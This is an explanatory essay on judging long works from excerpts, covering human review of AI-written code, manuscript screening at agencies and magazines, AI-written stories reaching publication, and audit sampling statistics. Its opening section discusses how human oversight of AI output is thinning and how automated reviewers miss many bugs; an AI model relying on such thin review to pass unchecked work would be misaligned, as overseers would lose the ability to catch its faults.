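# Judging long works from partial inspection: what excerpts reveal about the whole

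## What partial inspection is and how its accuracy is measured

Partial inspection means judging a whole work after reading only part of it. Literary agents do it when they turn down a novel after its opening pages, and auditors do it when they check some of a company's invoices and then give an opinion on its accounts. People who use AI systems do it more and more, because these systems produce text and code faster than anyone can read the output. It is an empirical question how well a judgment of the part predicts the one a reader would reach after reading everything.

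Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to replace its old water mains and receives a 300-page report, and an official has to decide whether to rely on it. If a page holds 500 words and the official reads 250 words a minute, reading the whole report takes ten hours and reading 30 pages takes one. Checking is slower than reading. If looking up figures and sources takes ten minutes a page, checking the whole report takes 50 hours and checking 30 pages takes five. These speeds are assumptions, but whatever the speeds, an official with time for 30 pages sees a tenth of the report.

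### How much people still read

The clearest evidence that people now work this way comes from code written at companies that build AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are the right measure here because someone would have to read them. The company calls human code review a new bottleneck. Osmani, who works at Anthropic, writes in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) that "not every line gets a careful human read anymore". An automated reviewer checks nearly every change, and the person who approves the change decides how closely to review it.

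Staff at OpenAI describe the same shift in stronger terms. Selsam (2026), in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, writes that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote Selsam, who reports barely looking at raw code anymore, and an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon. According to roon, staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced, although "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". Roon had already predicted that many developers would openly admit to no longer fully understanding the code they submit (The Decoder, *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy" on understanding their own AI-generated code*).

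That evidence comes from a handful of people, and there is little quantitative data from inside the companies. Bodkin and colleagues note that no leading AI lab publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what the models write, so they studied public code repositories instead. They examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the months up to June 2026. Formal review held up fairly well. Among changes with no detectable AI use, about 80% still received a review from a person other than the author, much as before. But human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines of code, with 36% as many as in early 2024 on changes that used AI and 46% as many on the rest.

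Those percentages could reflect growth in the amount of code rather than lazier reviewers. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, or 2.83 times the earlier amount. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before, they would leave about 35% as many per line. This matches the percentages only roughly, because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, but it is consistent with human attention staying about constant while the amount to read nearly tripled. Comments are also an indirect sign of attention, and private labs may differ from open projects.

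A survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders is consistent with this. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in the second result.

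Individual changes have become harder to check too. In *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents' fixes for real software bugs with reference solutions and found that the agents' fixes were consistently longer, even where success rates were high. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose output people cannot fully check unaided. It began largely from the worry that AI would produce work too difficult for experts to follow. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human oversight long before that happens. The water report is an example, since an engineer could understand any page of it but nobody has time to read them all.

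### Works, units and excerpts

A work is the long text or record being judged, such as the 300-page water report, a manuscript, a codebase or the log of an AI agent's actions. A unit is the smallest piece that a reader samples and scores. The obvious unit for the water report is a page, but a single claim would also do, and the choice affects the result. If a page has eight claims and one is false, a reader who scores whole pages may still give it a decent score, while a reader who scores each claim records one failure in eight. The excerpt is the part that the inspector reads, here 30 pages. A full reading is a judgment made after reading all 300 pages, and it is the standard for checking a judgment of the excerpt. This standard is imperfect because a tired reader can reach the last page without noticing a false figure in the middle.

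The official can choose the 30 pages in four ways. The simplest is to read the first 30. This keeps the argument in order and gives the reader the context that later pages assume, but a report usually opens with its summary and introduction, which may be much better or worse than the chapters that follow.

Drawing page numbers by lot gives a random sample, in which every page has a known chance of selection, in this case one in ten. Knowing these chances lets the official calculate how much the sample is likely to differ from the whole, without assuming anything about where the author did good work. The drawback is that the official may have to judge page 147 without having read page 146.

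The official might instead turn to the parts that look risky, such as the cost tables, the passages on lead and the final recommendation. Osmani describes engineers at Anthropic similarly asking whether a change touches a sensitive part of the system. A reader with a good sense of risk will find more faults per hour this way than by choosing pages at random. But those pages' scores are a poor guide to the average page, because the reader picked them for being unusual.

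In the remaining case, the author, a colleague or another AI system picks the passages for the official. The official's verdict then depends on the picker's competence and honesty as well as the official's own reading. The picker may also share the author's blind spots. In the survey Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote.

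Inspectors can mix these methods. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits of whether staff understand the work their models produce. They would pick some cases at random and others because they show warning signs.

### Three kinds of property

What the official wants to know about the report matters as much as which pages the official reads.

Average quality is any property of a work that equals the mean of its units' scores, such as the share of a report's factual claims that are true. Suppose the water report makes 2,400 factual claims, eight to a page, and 120 of them are false, so 95% are true. Thirty random pages hold 240 claims, of which 12 will be false, give or take a few. If the official finds 12, he can estimate that roughly 95% of the claims in the whole report are true.

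An isolated fault is a serious fault visible within one unit. For example, a table on page 212 of a 300-page report gives the cost of replacing the mains as $41 million, but the contractor's quotation it cites gives $410 million. A reader who checks the table against the quotation will find the error, but no one can find it from the other 299 pages, however carefully they read them.

A reader can't detect a whole-document fault from a single page. On page 40, the report gives the number of homes on the old mains as 60,000, but on page 260 it calculates the cost per household using 90,000. Each page reads well alone, so a reader would notice the fault only by comparing them. Omissions are also whole-document faults. If the report never considers relining the old pipes, which is cheaper than replacing them, a reader can be sure of the omission only after reading the whole report.

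How well an excerpt predicts the whole may therefore differ for each of the three properties, even when the report, the 30 pages and the reader are the same. Evidence that excerpts predict average quality does not show that they predict the other two properties.

### Measures of accuracy

Some inspections end in a score and others in a decision to pass or reject, and the two need different measures of accuracy. For scores, suppose that five reports each receive two marks out of 100, one from a reader who read 30 pages and one from a reader who read the whole report.

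| Report | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| 30-page excerpt | 55 | 50 | 70 | 85 | 90 |

Correlation measures how closely the two rows rise and fall together. For each report, take the distance of the excerpt score *x* from the average excerpt score, and multiply it by the distance of the full score *y* from the average full score. Add up the products and scale the sum so that it lies between −1 and 1:

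*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² · Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

Both averages here are 70 and the products add up to 1,050, so the correlation is 1,050 / √(1,250 × 1,000), or about 0.94. A correlation of 1 would mean that the full scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the excerpt scores, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

Rank correlation measures how well two sets of scores agree on order, regardless of the size of the scores. One version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of works that both readers put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five reports make ten pairs, and the two readers disagree only about the order of A and B, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. Rank correlation suits an editor who wants the best manuscripts in a pile and does not need their exact scores.

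A constant bias changes neither measure. If every excerpt score were 20 points higher, perhaps because all five authors had polished their openings, the correlation would still be 0.94 and tau 0.8. But a reader who accepted every report scoring above 65 would now accept all five instead of three.

For decisions to pass or reject, one counts errors. Suppose that officials inspect 1,000 reports, of which 100 contain a serious fault.

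| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound reports | 855 | 45 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of faulty reports that the inspection passes, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound reports that it rejects, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Someone who has to rely on the passed reports will care most about how many of them are sound, here 855 of 915, or 93%. That is only slightly higher than the 90% of reports that were sound before inspection. This share also depends heavily on how many of the inspected reports are faulty. If 500 of the 1,000 reports were faulty and the two error rates stayed the same, only 61% of the passed reports would be sound.

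A single accuracy figure can hide all this. Wang and colleagues define the verifiability of an AI agent's work as the expected agreement between a person's verdict and the true one, which rightly focuses on whether a person can tell good work from bad. But if agreement means the share of correct verdicts, the officials in the table score 89.5%, while an official who passed all 1,000 reports unread would score 90%. When faults are rare, readers also need to know the miss rate.

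Published figures on Anthropic's automated code reviewer show that a reviewer can miss many bugs even when engineers rarely reject its findings. The company went back over the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release, a miss rate of about two-thirds. Osmani reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. Both figures can be true because the engineers grade only what the reviewer flags, not the bugs it misses. (The 1% is a share of alarms, whereas the false alarm rate is a share of sound changes.) The miss rate over all bugs could be lower than two-thirds, because the bugs in this sample were hard cases that had already slipped past the engineers.

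The correlation can also be high when the miss rate is high. Suppose the false cost figure is on page 212 of report E, the best of the five, and that page scores 0 instead of 90 once somebody notices the error. The report's average over 300 pages drops from 90 to 89.7, and the correlation across the five reports is still 0.94. But a random sample of 30 pages leaves out page 212 nine times in ten, so the miss rate for that fault in that report is 90%, even for an official who never overlooks an error on a page they read.

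Some of this gap remains even when only average quality matters. Suppose that excerpt scores and full scores both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, and that a reader rejects the bottom 5% by excerpt. The reader will still accept around 36% of the works that a full reading would place in the bottom 5%. This happens because correlation describes the whole range of works, most of which lie near the middle, far from the ones a reader most wants to catch.

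### Four views and what divides them

Fields differ on how much of a long work someone must read to judge it. Many people in publishing think a few pages are enough to reject a manuscript. Auditors rely on a random sample if they have calculated the risk of a wrong conclusion and consider it acceptable. In the strict tradition of code review, someone must read every line before the code is merged. Some AI oversight researchers propose that AI systems read everything and show people the passages that matter.

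The disagreement is about four questions. Is quality spread evenly enough through a work that page 5 resembles page 205? Do the faults that matter show in single passages, like the $41 million, or only when distant passages are compared, like the two counts of homes? How reliable is a full reading, given that two people who read all 300 pages may disagree about the report? And do authors adapt to the inspection, for example by putting their effort into the first 30 pages when they know the official stops there?

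## The view that a few pages are enough: how publishers screen manuscripts

Publishers and magazines receive far more unsolicited manuscripts, called the slush pile, than their staff can read. Many editors and literary agents reject most submissions after a page or less. They would probably say that when an early page is bad, the later pages are bad too.

### Why editors stop early

A 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read at 250 words a minute. Nelson Literary Agency (2022), an American firm, received 8,539 queries from authors offering books in 2022. One person would need about 51,000 hours, or 25 working years, to read that many novels in full. Reading the first 1,250 words of each would take about 700 hours. Magazines face the same problem with shorter works. According to Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley*, its staff had 2,800 short stories to read after opening to submissions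 for two weeks.

The first argument for stopping early is that weak prose shows immediately. A writer who writes poor sentences on page 1 will rarely have improved by page 200, so the first page is good evidence about the rest. The agents Megibow and Vicente posted their decisions online as they worked through batches of queries. Megibow rejected one fantasy novel as grammatically weak and in the wrong genre, and accepted another despite some generic tropes, adding "Great writing wins!"

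Most submissions also fail, however long the editor spends on them. In the Kenyon Review's *Reading for No, Reading for Yes* (2018), the editor of a literary journal describes "reading toward a no". If rejection is the most likely outcome, it makes sense to reach it quickly. When a first paragraph lacks spark or confidence, this editor reads on partly to confirm that first impression, which the editor thinks is "probably right" in most cases.

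A wrong rejection does very little harm to the person who makes it. The pile holds other good manuscripts, and the author can try elsewhere. Nelson writes in a standard rejection letter that the project "might be right for another agent". An author copied the letter to QueryTracker, a site that collects agents' replies.

These are good reasons for a busy editor, but the belief that first impressions are usually right is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submissions are worth publishing, and an editor reads a page of each and then reads 50 in full.

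| | Rejected after a page | Read in full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth publishing | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Not worth publishing | 945 | 35 | 980 |

The editor is right about 945 of the 950 rejections, or 99.5%, but the other five are a quarter of the good manuscripts. The editor won't learn about these mistakes from experience, because they never read the rest of a rejected manuscript.

If the fault is "not worth publishing", that lost quarter is the false alarm rate. The miss rate is 35 of 980, or under 4%, and those 35 do little harm because the editor reads them to the end before buying any. For the official with the water report, wrongly rejecting a sound report means paying for another, but wrongly passing a faulty one could cost the city hundreds of millions of dollars, and no full reading follows to catch the mistake. Publishers' practice therefore supports rejecting a work on a few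 bad pages, but not accepting one on a few good pages, which publishers don't do either.

### From query to offer

An author looking for an agent first sends a query, a letter describing the book, usually with some sample pages. An agent who likes the query asks for the full manuscript, sometimes after asking for a longer excerpt. If the whole book is good enough, the agent offers to represent the author and then tries to sell the book to a publisher, where editors also read it.

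Agents read the query letter first, so they sometimes reject a manuscript without judging its opening pages. Crockett, another agent who posted decisions online, rejected a crime novel whose query had five paragraphs about the author's life, three sentences about the manuscript and no sample. Crockett also turned down a young adult fantasy because the query read like a copy of the novel *Seraphina* with the names changed.

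Magazines can judge the story itself. First readers, who are mostly unpaid, go through the slush pile and recommend a few stories to the editors. In *The Ballad of the Slush Reader*, García-Rosas describes doing this for the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, where a senior staff member has to approve each recommendation. First readers there use their own judgment but also learn the editor's preferences. García-Rosas wouldn't recommend even an amazing zombie story to Clarkesworld, because its guidelines rule zombies out, but might recommend it at another magazine.

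Clarke (2026), the magazine's editor, reports in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* that 179 of the 14,805 submissions in 2025, or 1.21%, reached the second round, where staff read each story several times. That was 20 fewer than in 2024, even though submissions had risen. Clarke's explanation is that editors did more of the first-round reading and are pickier than first readers. Whether an opening gets a story into the second round thus depends partly on who reads it. Acceptances still rose slightly, so the stricter screening didn't leave the magazine short of stories it wanted, but the numbers don't show whether the editors also turned away good ones.

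Diabolical Plots, another magazine of short fiction, gives a fuller breakdown. Steffen, in *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)*, counts 1,797 submissions, of which the magazine rejected 1,676, or 93%, in the first round. Of the 80 stories that got a yes or a no in the final round, it accepted 25, or 31%. (Authors withdrew 30 of the others, and the magazine disqualified seven and asked for four rewrites.)

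### What an agency's counts can show

Nelson Literary Agency's counts follow books through a similar funnel over five years.

| Year | Queries | Full manuscripts requested | Requested manuscripts with an offer from any agency | New clients signed by Nelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | over 20,000 (estimate) | 442 | 110 (25%) | 14 |
| 2019 | over 14,000 (estimate) | 354 | 127 (36%) | 14 |
| 2020 | 13,561 | 430 | 106 (25%) | 13 |
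| 2021 | 13,932 | 353 | 111 (31%) | 3 |
| 2022 | 8,539 | 287 | 64 (22%) | 4 |

Queries fell partly because the agents stopped accepting them for long stretches. In 2022 the agency asked for a full manuscript about 3.4% of the time, and 22% of those manuscripts got an offer of representation from some agency. Over the five years, 518 of the 1,866 manuscripts requested, or 28%, got an offer. This is a rough measure of how often a manuscript with a promising opening still appeals to agents once they read all of it. It is a generous measure, because an offer from one agent at any agency is enough to count.

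In 2017, agents at Nelson Literary Agency read 667 full manuscripts and offered to represent 22 of them, or 3%. Other agencies made offers on 91 of them. Even if all 22 were among the 91, other agencies wanted 69 books for which Nelson's agents had made no offer. In a reply to a reader's comment under its 2020 figures, the agency says that it turns down projects that go to other agents and sell.

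Whichever measure one uses, most manuscripts with promising openings turn out to be books the reader doesn't want. Sometimes the reason is taste or the market, and sometimes it is a fault that no opening could show. For example, the journal editor in the Kenyon Review enjoys a story until about halfway through, when the plot takes an unconvincing turn.

The counts test openings less strictly than the table suggests, because some requests did not begin with a cold query. In 2022 Kristin Nelson requested 61 manuscripts, about 70% of them through referrals or pitch events, and Joanna MacKenzie requested 227, about 17% of them by those routes. Excluding the roughly 80 manuscripts that came through referrals or pitch events lowers the share of queries that led to a request from 3.4% to about 2.4%.

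It is impossible to tell from these counts how many good books the agency rejected. In 2022, authors offered it more than 8,200 books whose full text it never saw. If only one in a hundred of those deserved an offer, the agents missed over 80 good books, more than the 64 they read and made offers on. If one in a thousand did, they missed about eight. To find out, the agency would have to draw a random sample of the rejected queries, ask for those manuscripts too, and read them without knowing which ones came from rejected queries. At six hours a book, a sample of 300 would take 1,800 hours, and an agency has little commercial reason to do this.

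The agency put its newsletter on hiatus after the 2022 counts, and more recent figures come from individuals. A nonfiction agent who writes as Not So Secret Agent reports in *How many clients does a literary agent actually have?* receiving more than 500 approaches a year and signing eight new clients in 2025. Some of the agent's colleagues get over 5,000 queries. One agency told the editing firm The Darling Axe that it receives 200 to 400 submissions a month and takes on only a few a year (*Literary representation*).

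In *Querying Stats & My Experience Getting 14 Offers of Literary Representation* (2025), protagonistkate describes querying 60 agents about one book. Eleven sent form rejections, and 26 asked for more material, of whom 14 made offers. The other 23 queries ended in silence or withdrawal, perhaps because the author accepted an offer within 19 days. Of the 37 agents who clearly answered, 30% rejected a book that 14 others offered to represent. That percentage is weak evidence about other manuscripts, because it comes from a single book that the author wrote about because it did so well. But the record does show experienced agents disagreeing about the same query at the same time.

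### Resubmitting a prizewinner

Chuck Ross, a freelance writer in Los Angeles, set out to catch publishers wrongly rejecting manuscripts. Now I Know's *The Surprising Way to Get Rejected* traces the idea to a manuscript of his own, in which readers had to break a seal on the last few pages to reach the climax. Every publisher returned it with the seal intact. This is fair evidence that none of them finished the book, but it doesn't show whether they were wrong to stop.

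Ross then turned to Jerzy Kosinski's novel *Steps*, which had won the National Book Award in 1969 and, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *Hoaxes Throughout History*, had sold over 400,000 copies by 1975. That year Ross typed out 21 pages and sent them to four publishers under a false name. All four rejected them, including Random House, which had published the novel. Kosinski suggested sending the whole text next time, and two years later Ross did. Time's *Books* reported that, in all, 14 publishers and 13 agents had failed to recognise *Steps*, and none had taken it. Ross later tried something similar on film agents with a lightly disguised script.

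The story is embarrassing for publishers, but it doesn't show how often they wrongly reject manuscripts. Some of the replies didn't judge the novel. One agent had no time for unsolicited fiction, another had no record of receiving the manuscript, and Random House sent a form letter. Not all the judgments were based on excerpts, either. Houghton Mifflin, which published three of Kosinski's other books, replied that several people had read the novel and admired the writing, and even compared it to Kosinski's. They turned the novel down because it "doesn't add up to a satisfactory whole". Someone who had read the whole book could reasonably think that about an experimental novel made of short, loosely connected episodes. One agent called the book too fragmented to be a good commercial bet, which may have been true of an unknown author's first novel in 1977, even though a jury had given the book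 a prize eight years before.

Low acceptance rates also make Ross's 27 rejections hard to interpret. If each of 27 firms accepted 1% of submissions regardless of quality, all of them would reject a given book 76% of the time. If the firms recognised merit well enough to give *Steps* a 5% chance at each, five times the usual rate, all 27 would still reject it about a quarter of the time. Measuring how often publishers misjudge manuscripts would require many books, good and bad, and readers who didn't know which were which.

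Stories of famous authors' early rejections have a related weakness. *Book Success Prediction with Pretrained Sentence Embeddings and Readability Scores* (Khalifa and Islam, 2020) cites the rejections of J.K. Rowling, C.S. Lewis and Vladimir Nabokov as evidence that editors' judgment is unreliable. We know of those rejections because another publisher accepted the books. Good books that every publisher rejected leave no such stories, and neither do the thousands of bad books that publishers were right to reject.

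### Predicting ratings from the opening

Khalifa and Islam compared openings with whole books, using a program in place of an editor. They took 1,003 published books and called a book successful if readers on the review site Goodreads rated it at least 3.5 out of 5 on average. By that standard, 654 succeeded. The program converted each sentence into a list of 512 numbers that roughly captured its meaning, cut the text into 50 chunks and averaged the lists within each chunk. A neural network then predicted success from these averages and five standard measures of reading difficulty.

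They scored the predictions with a weighted F1 score, which combines two measures. For the successful books, precision is the share of the program's "successful" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of successful books that it finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weighted F1 score is the average of the F1 scores for successful and unsuccessful books, with each class weighted by its share of the books. Guessing "successful" for all 1,003 books would have a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 1 on the successful books, for an F1 of 0.79, and an F1 of 0 on the others. The weighted score would be 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. On the books that Khalifa and Islam held back for testing, this strategy scored 0.506.

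| Text given to the program | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| First 1,000 sentences | 0.720 |
| First 5,000 sentences | 0.685 |
| First 10,000 sentences | 0.698 |
| Last 1,000 sentences | 0.672 |
| Full book | 0.708 |
| None (always guess "successful") | 0.506 |

The program scored higher with a book's opening than with the full book (0.720 against 0.708), probably because it handled long texts badly. The full book includes the opening, so a competent reader who had all of it could ignore the rest and do no worse. With 1,000 sentences, each of the program's 50 chunks is an average of 20 sentences. In a book of 5,000 sentences, each is an average of 100, which mostly hides whatever was distinctive about any one sentence. Khalifa and Islam suspect this themselves. Their other results support this explanation, since four of the six programs they compare on both lengths did slightly better with the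 full book, including their own network without the readability measures (0.685 against 0.674). The opening's advantage is also small for a test on part of a collection of 1,003 books.

With the opening alone, the program's scores varied widely by genre, from 0.795 on drama and poetry to 0.597 on detective stories and 0.366 on science fiction. Khalifa and Islam think this is because detective stories and science fiction depend on plot and twists, which take more understanding than their program had. That would fit the idea that some qualities belong to the whole book and can't be judged from its first chapters. But the program may also have learned to predict success too often, which would have lowered its scores on these two genres because they were the only ones in which unsuccessful books outnumbered successful ones.

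None of this gives much support to rejecting a manuscript after one page. At 15 words a sentence, 1,000 sentences is 15,000 words, which is an hour's reading and nearly a third of a 50,000-word book. Publishers had already accepted every book in the collection, so it mostly lacked the weak manuscripts that editors say they can spot at once. The result also reflects the tools of 2020. Current models can process a whole novel at once, without averaging its sentences.

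### Whether AI prose has weakened the signal

The argument from weak prose assumes that people who can't construct a good story usually can't write a clean paragraph either. AI systems could make this assumption false, because they write clean paragraphs for anyone who asks.

In February 2023, when Clarkesworld closed to submissions for a time, 38% of the month's submissions were spam that led to bans (Willison, 2023, *A Concerning Trend*). At first, such stories were easy to recognize early on in the reading. In Intelligencer's *The Internet's AI Slop Problem Is Only Going to Get Worse*, Clarke describes a typical one, which opens in the year 2250-something with the environment collapsing and three scientists who can save everyone. It gives each scientist a paragraph, and then the problem is suddenly solved, with a major part of the plot missing.

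Since then Clarke has added an automated check that moves suspicious stories into a separate queue. Clarke reads that queue personally, bans an author only when certain, and moves wrongly flagged stories back. The magazine has published some of those. In 2025 it received about 130 more stories a month that looked AI-assisted or AI-translated, but not clearly enough for a ban. They accounted for roughly the whole increase in submissions. More of them than before were partly AI-generated. According to Clarke, none had a chance of reaching the second round.

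So ordinary screening still seemed to work at one experienced magazine in 2025. But Clarke can count only the stories that raised suspicion, and an AI-written story good enough to raise none would be counted as an ordinary submission.

In 2026 several magazines found that they had published AI stories. In October the editor of Apex Magazine wrote in *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI* that over a few weeks several publishers and magazines, including Apex, had admitted to publishing an AI story or nearly doing so. Apex's *AI Statement* says that the magazine took down a story on suspicion of AI assistance, and that another story, under a pen name whose work several publications had recently removed, had made the shortlist for a "year's best" anthology. Translunar Travelers Lounge's *ttls statement on ai generated stories* (2026) promises that the editors will try to catch any more AI stories before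 publication, but warns that they will make mistakes.

These stories passed much more than a first-page check, since editors chose them for publication and, in one case, for a shortlist. If the suspicions are right, neither an excerpt nor a full reading exposed the problem. The Martello Journal's *We Got Hosed* (2026) explains how that can happen. After an anonymous tip, the journal's editors ran a piece they had published through two AI detectors, both of which flagged it, and reread it more closely. They are now very confident that an AI system wrote it, which the contributor denies. The piece touched on the editors' own views about AI, and they think they enjoyed the agreement so much that they overlooked flaws they might otherwise have caught.

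These magazines don't want AI-written fiction however good it is, so accepting a story can be a mistake under their rules even if the editors judged its quality correctly. Clarke wrote in May 2025 that the output of these tools was nowhere near the magazine's standards. The cases from 2026 suggest that some of it now meets the standards of editors who are looking out for it, at least when they don't know it is AI-written. Nobody knows how common this is, since we only hear about the cases that somebody noticed.

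AI stories can add to an editor's reading even if they fail on a full reading. In the example of 1,000 submissions, the editor's one-page test let through 35 of the 980 weak manuscripts. Suppose smoother prose raises that share from under 4% to 10%. The editor now has to read 113 manuscripts in full instead of 50, and the share worth publishing falls from 30% to 13%. To save time, the editor has to demand more of the first page, which will also reject more of the good manuscripts.

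An editor could instead rely on things outside the text, such as a referral, a known name or an AI detector. Referrals and known names favour authors who already have connections, and Clarke accepts the extra work of checking suspicious stories to keep the magazine open to newcomers. Detectors lead to false accusations, and Translunar Travelers Lounge thinks the risk is higher for translated work, for previously unpublished authors, and for those who write in a second language or come from non-Western cultures. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, makes a similar complaint about the program that flagged three winning stories from the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) describes a prize scandal in which the writer was eventually exonerated, and notes that all the authors accused in that year's award scandals were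 nonwhite.

The official with the water report can't use the editor's quickest test, which is to judge the quality of the prose. An AI system will write the page with the wrong $41 million figure as smoothly as the pages around it. The official therefore has to check the page's claims, and good prose in the first 30 pages is no reason to skip the other 270.

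## The view that a random sample is enough if its risk is calculated: how auditors sample

A company's auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole but rarely checks every transaction behind them, since a large retailer may record millions of sales a year. The auditor picks some transactions, compares each with its invoice or payment, and uses the results to judge the rest. An auditor who picks the transactions at random can calculate the risk that the sample is misleading, while an editor who stops reading after a page can only judge from experience how often that is a mistake.

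Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the rules in *AS 2315*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It lets them accept some uncertainty when examining everything would cost too much relative to the harm a wrong conclusion could do. In the rare cases where this trade-off doesn't justify any uncertainty, they have to examine everything. Auditors in many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing 530. Its Irish and British editions, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) and FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), have almost the same wording.

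### The risk an auditor accepts

Sampling risk is the risk that an auditor who tests a sample will reach a different conclusion than if they had applied the same test to every item. The auditor might accept accounts that contain a serious error (a miss) or reject accounts that are sound (a false alarm). Auditors worry mainly about misses, because after a false alarm they do more work, which usually exposes the mistake, but they do no more work on accounts that have passed.

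Before sampling, the auditor sets the tolerable misstatement, which is the amount of error an account can contain without making the financial statements misleading. The auditor then projects the errors found in the sample to the whole account. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds that they overstate the account by $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the items, so the projected error is $60,000. If the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, the projected error exceeds it. A projection of $10,000 would be comfortably below the limit. Even $45,000 would be too close, because a different 50 items might easily have produced a projection above $50,000.

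The official could likewise set a tolerable number of false claims. If the limit is 150, a report with 12 false claims on 30 random pages narrowly passes, because another 30 pages might well have contained 15.

Under ISA 530, auditors can also treat an error as an anomaly, or one-off, only in "extremely rare circumstances", after further work has shown that it doesn't affect the remaining items. An official who finds one bad page in a sample of 30 should likewise assume that the report has about ten bad pages.

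### The chance of missing every fault

Suppose that a share *p* of the pages is faulty. A page drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and two such pages are both sound with probability (1 − *p*)². The chance that *n* random pages include no faulty page at all is therefore:

P(miss every fault) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If three of the 300 pages are faulty, *p* is 0.01, and 30 random pages miss all three with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The formula assumes that the official could draw the same page twice. If the official never repeats a page, the first page is sound with probability 297/300, the second with probability 296/299, and so on. Multiplying all 30 fractions gives a slightly lower chance of missing all three, 73%.

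This correction is large when the sample covers much of the report. A 95% chance of finding at least one of the three faulty pages requires checking 299 pages by the simple formula, but only 189 by the exact calculation. At ten minutes a page, checking 189 pages takes over 31 hours, compared with 50 for the whole report.

| Faulty pages among 300 | Chance that 30 random pages miss them all | Random pages needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
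|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 285 |
| 3 | 73% | 189 |
| 15 | 20% | 54 |
| 30 | 4% | 28 |

A sample of 30 pages will usually expose a report that is bad throughout, but it will usually miss a few isolated faults.

The length of a work has little effect on how well a random sample detects a given rate of faults. If 1% of the pages in a 3,000-page report are faulty, 30 random pages miss them all 74% of the time, almost the same as for a 300-page report. ISA 530 accordingly lists the number of items in a large population as having a negligible effect on sample size. Length does matter when the number of faulty pages is fixed. If each report has a single faulty page, 30 random pages miss it 90% of the time in the shorter report and 99% of the time in the longer one, because they cover a hundredth of the longer report instead of a tenth.

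Often the official will find no faults in the sample and want to know how many the report could still contain. The usual approach is to look for the fault rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke, by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 clean pages the limit is 3/30, or 10%, which is 30 pages of the report. The exact calculation gives 27, so a checker who finds no faults in five hours still can't rule out 27 faulty pages at the usual 95% confidence.

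An example from the PCAOB uses the same arithmetic. An auditor tests whether staff followed a required procedure, such as approving each payment, and can tolerate failures in 5% of cases. If 60 random cases show no failures, the auditor may rely on the procedure, which fits that arithmetic, since 3/60 is 5%. If they show two failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high, even though 2/60 is 3.3%, because a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer failures 42% of the time if the true failure rate were 5%.

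Thirty clean pages hold 240 true claims, but counting claims instead of pages gives a limit of 3/240, or 1.25%, only if the official draws claims one by one from all over the report. The eight claims on a page often come from the same source, so if one is false, the others are more likely to be false too. If the claims on each page were always all true or all false, the 240 claims would be no more informative than 30, and the limit would still be 10%.

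### Random samples and judgmental ones

Under ISA 530, a sample is statistical only if the auditor selects the items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. Any other sample is non-statistical, and auditors often call it judgmental. The ISA and PCAOB standards both allow either kind. The PCAOB says that both can provide enough evidence when auditors use them properly, and that statistical samples cost more in training, design and selection. A non-statistical sample should ordinarily be at least as large as a well-designed statistical one.

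However, an auditor who picks items by judgment can't calculate the sample's risk. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, describes this as losing "the measured bound on misstatement". Thirty pages that an experienced engineer considers typical may well be a good guide to the water report, but no one can calculate how good a guide they are.

Some selection methods look random but aren't quite. In systematic selection, the auditor starts at a random point and takes, say, every tenth item. This works unless the items follow a pattern with the same interval, as they would if every tenth page of a report were a summary table. In haphazard selection, the auditor picks items without any method while trying to avoid bias. IAASA's edition rules this out for statistical sampling.

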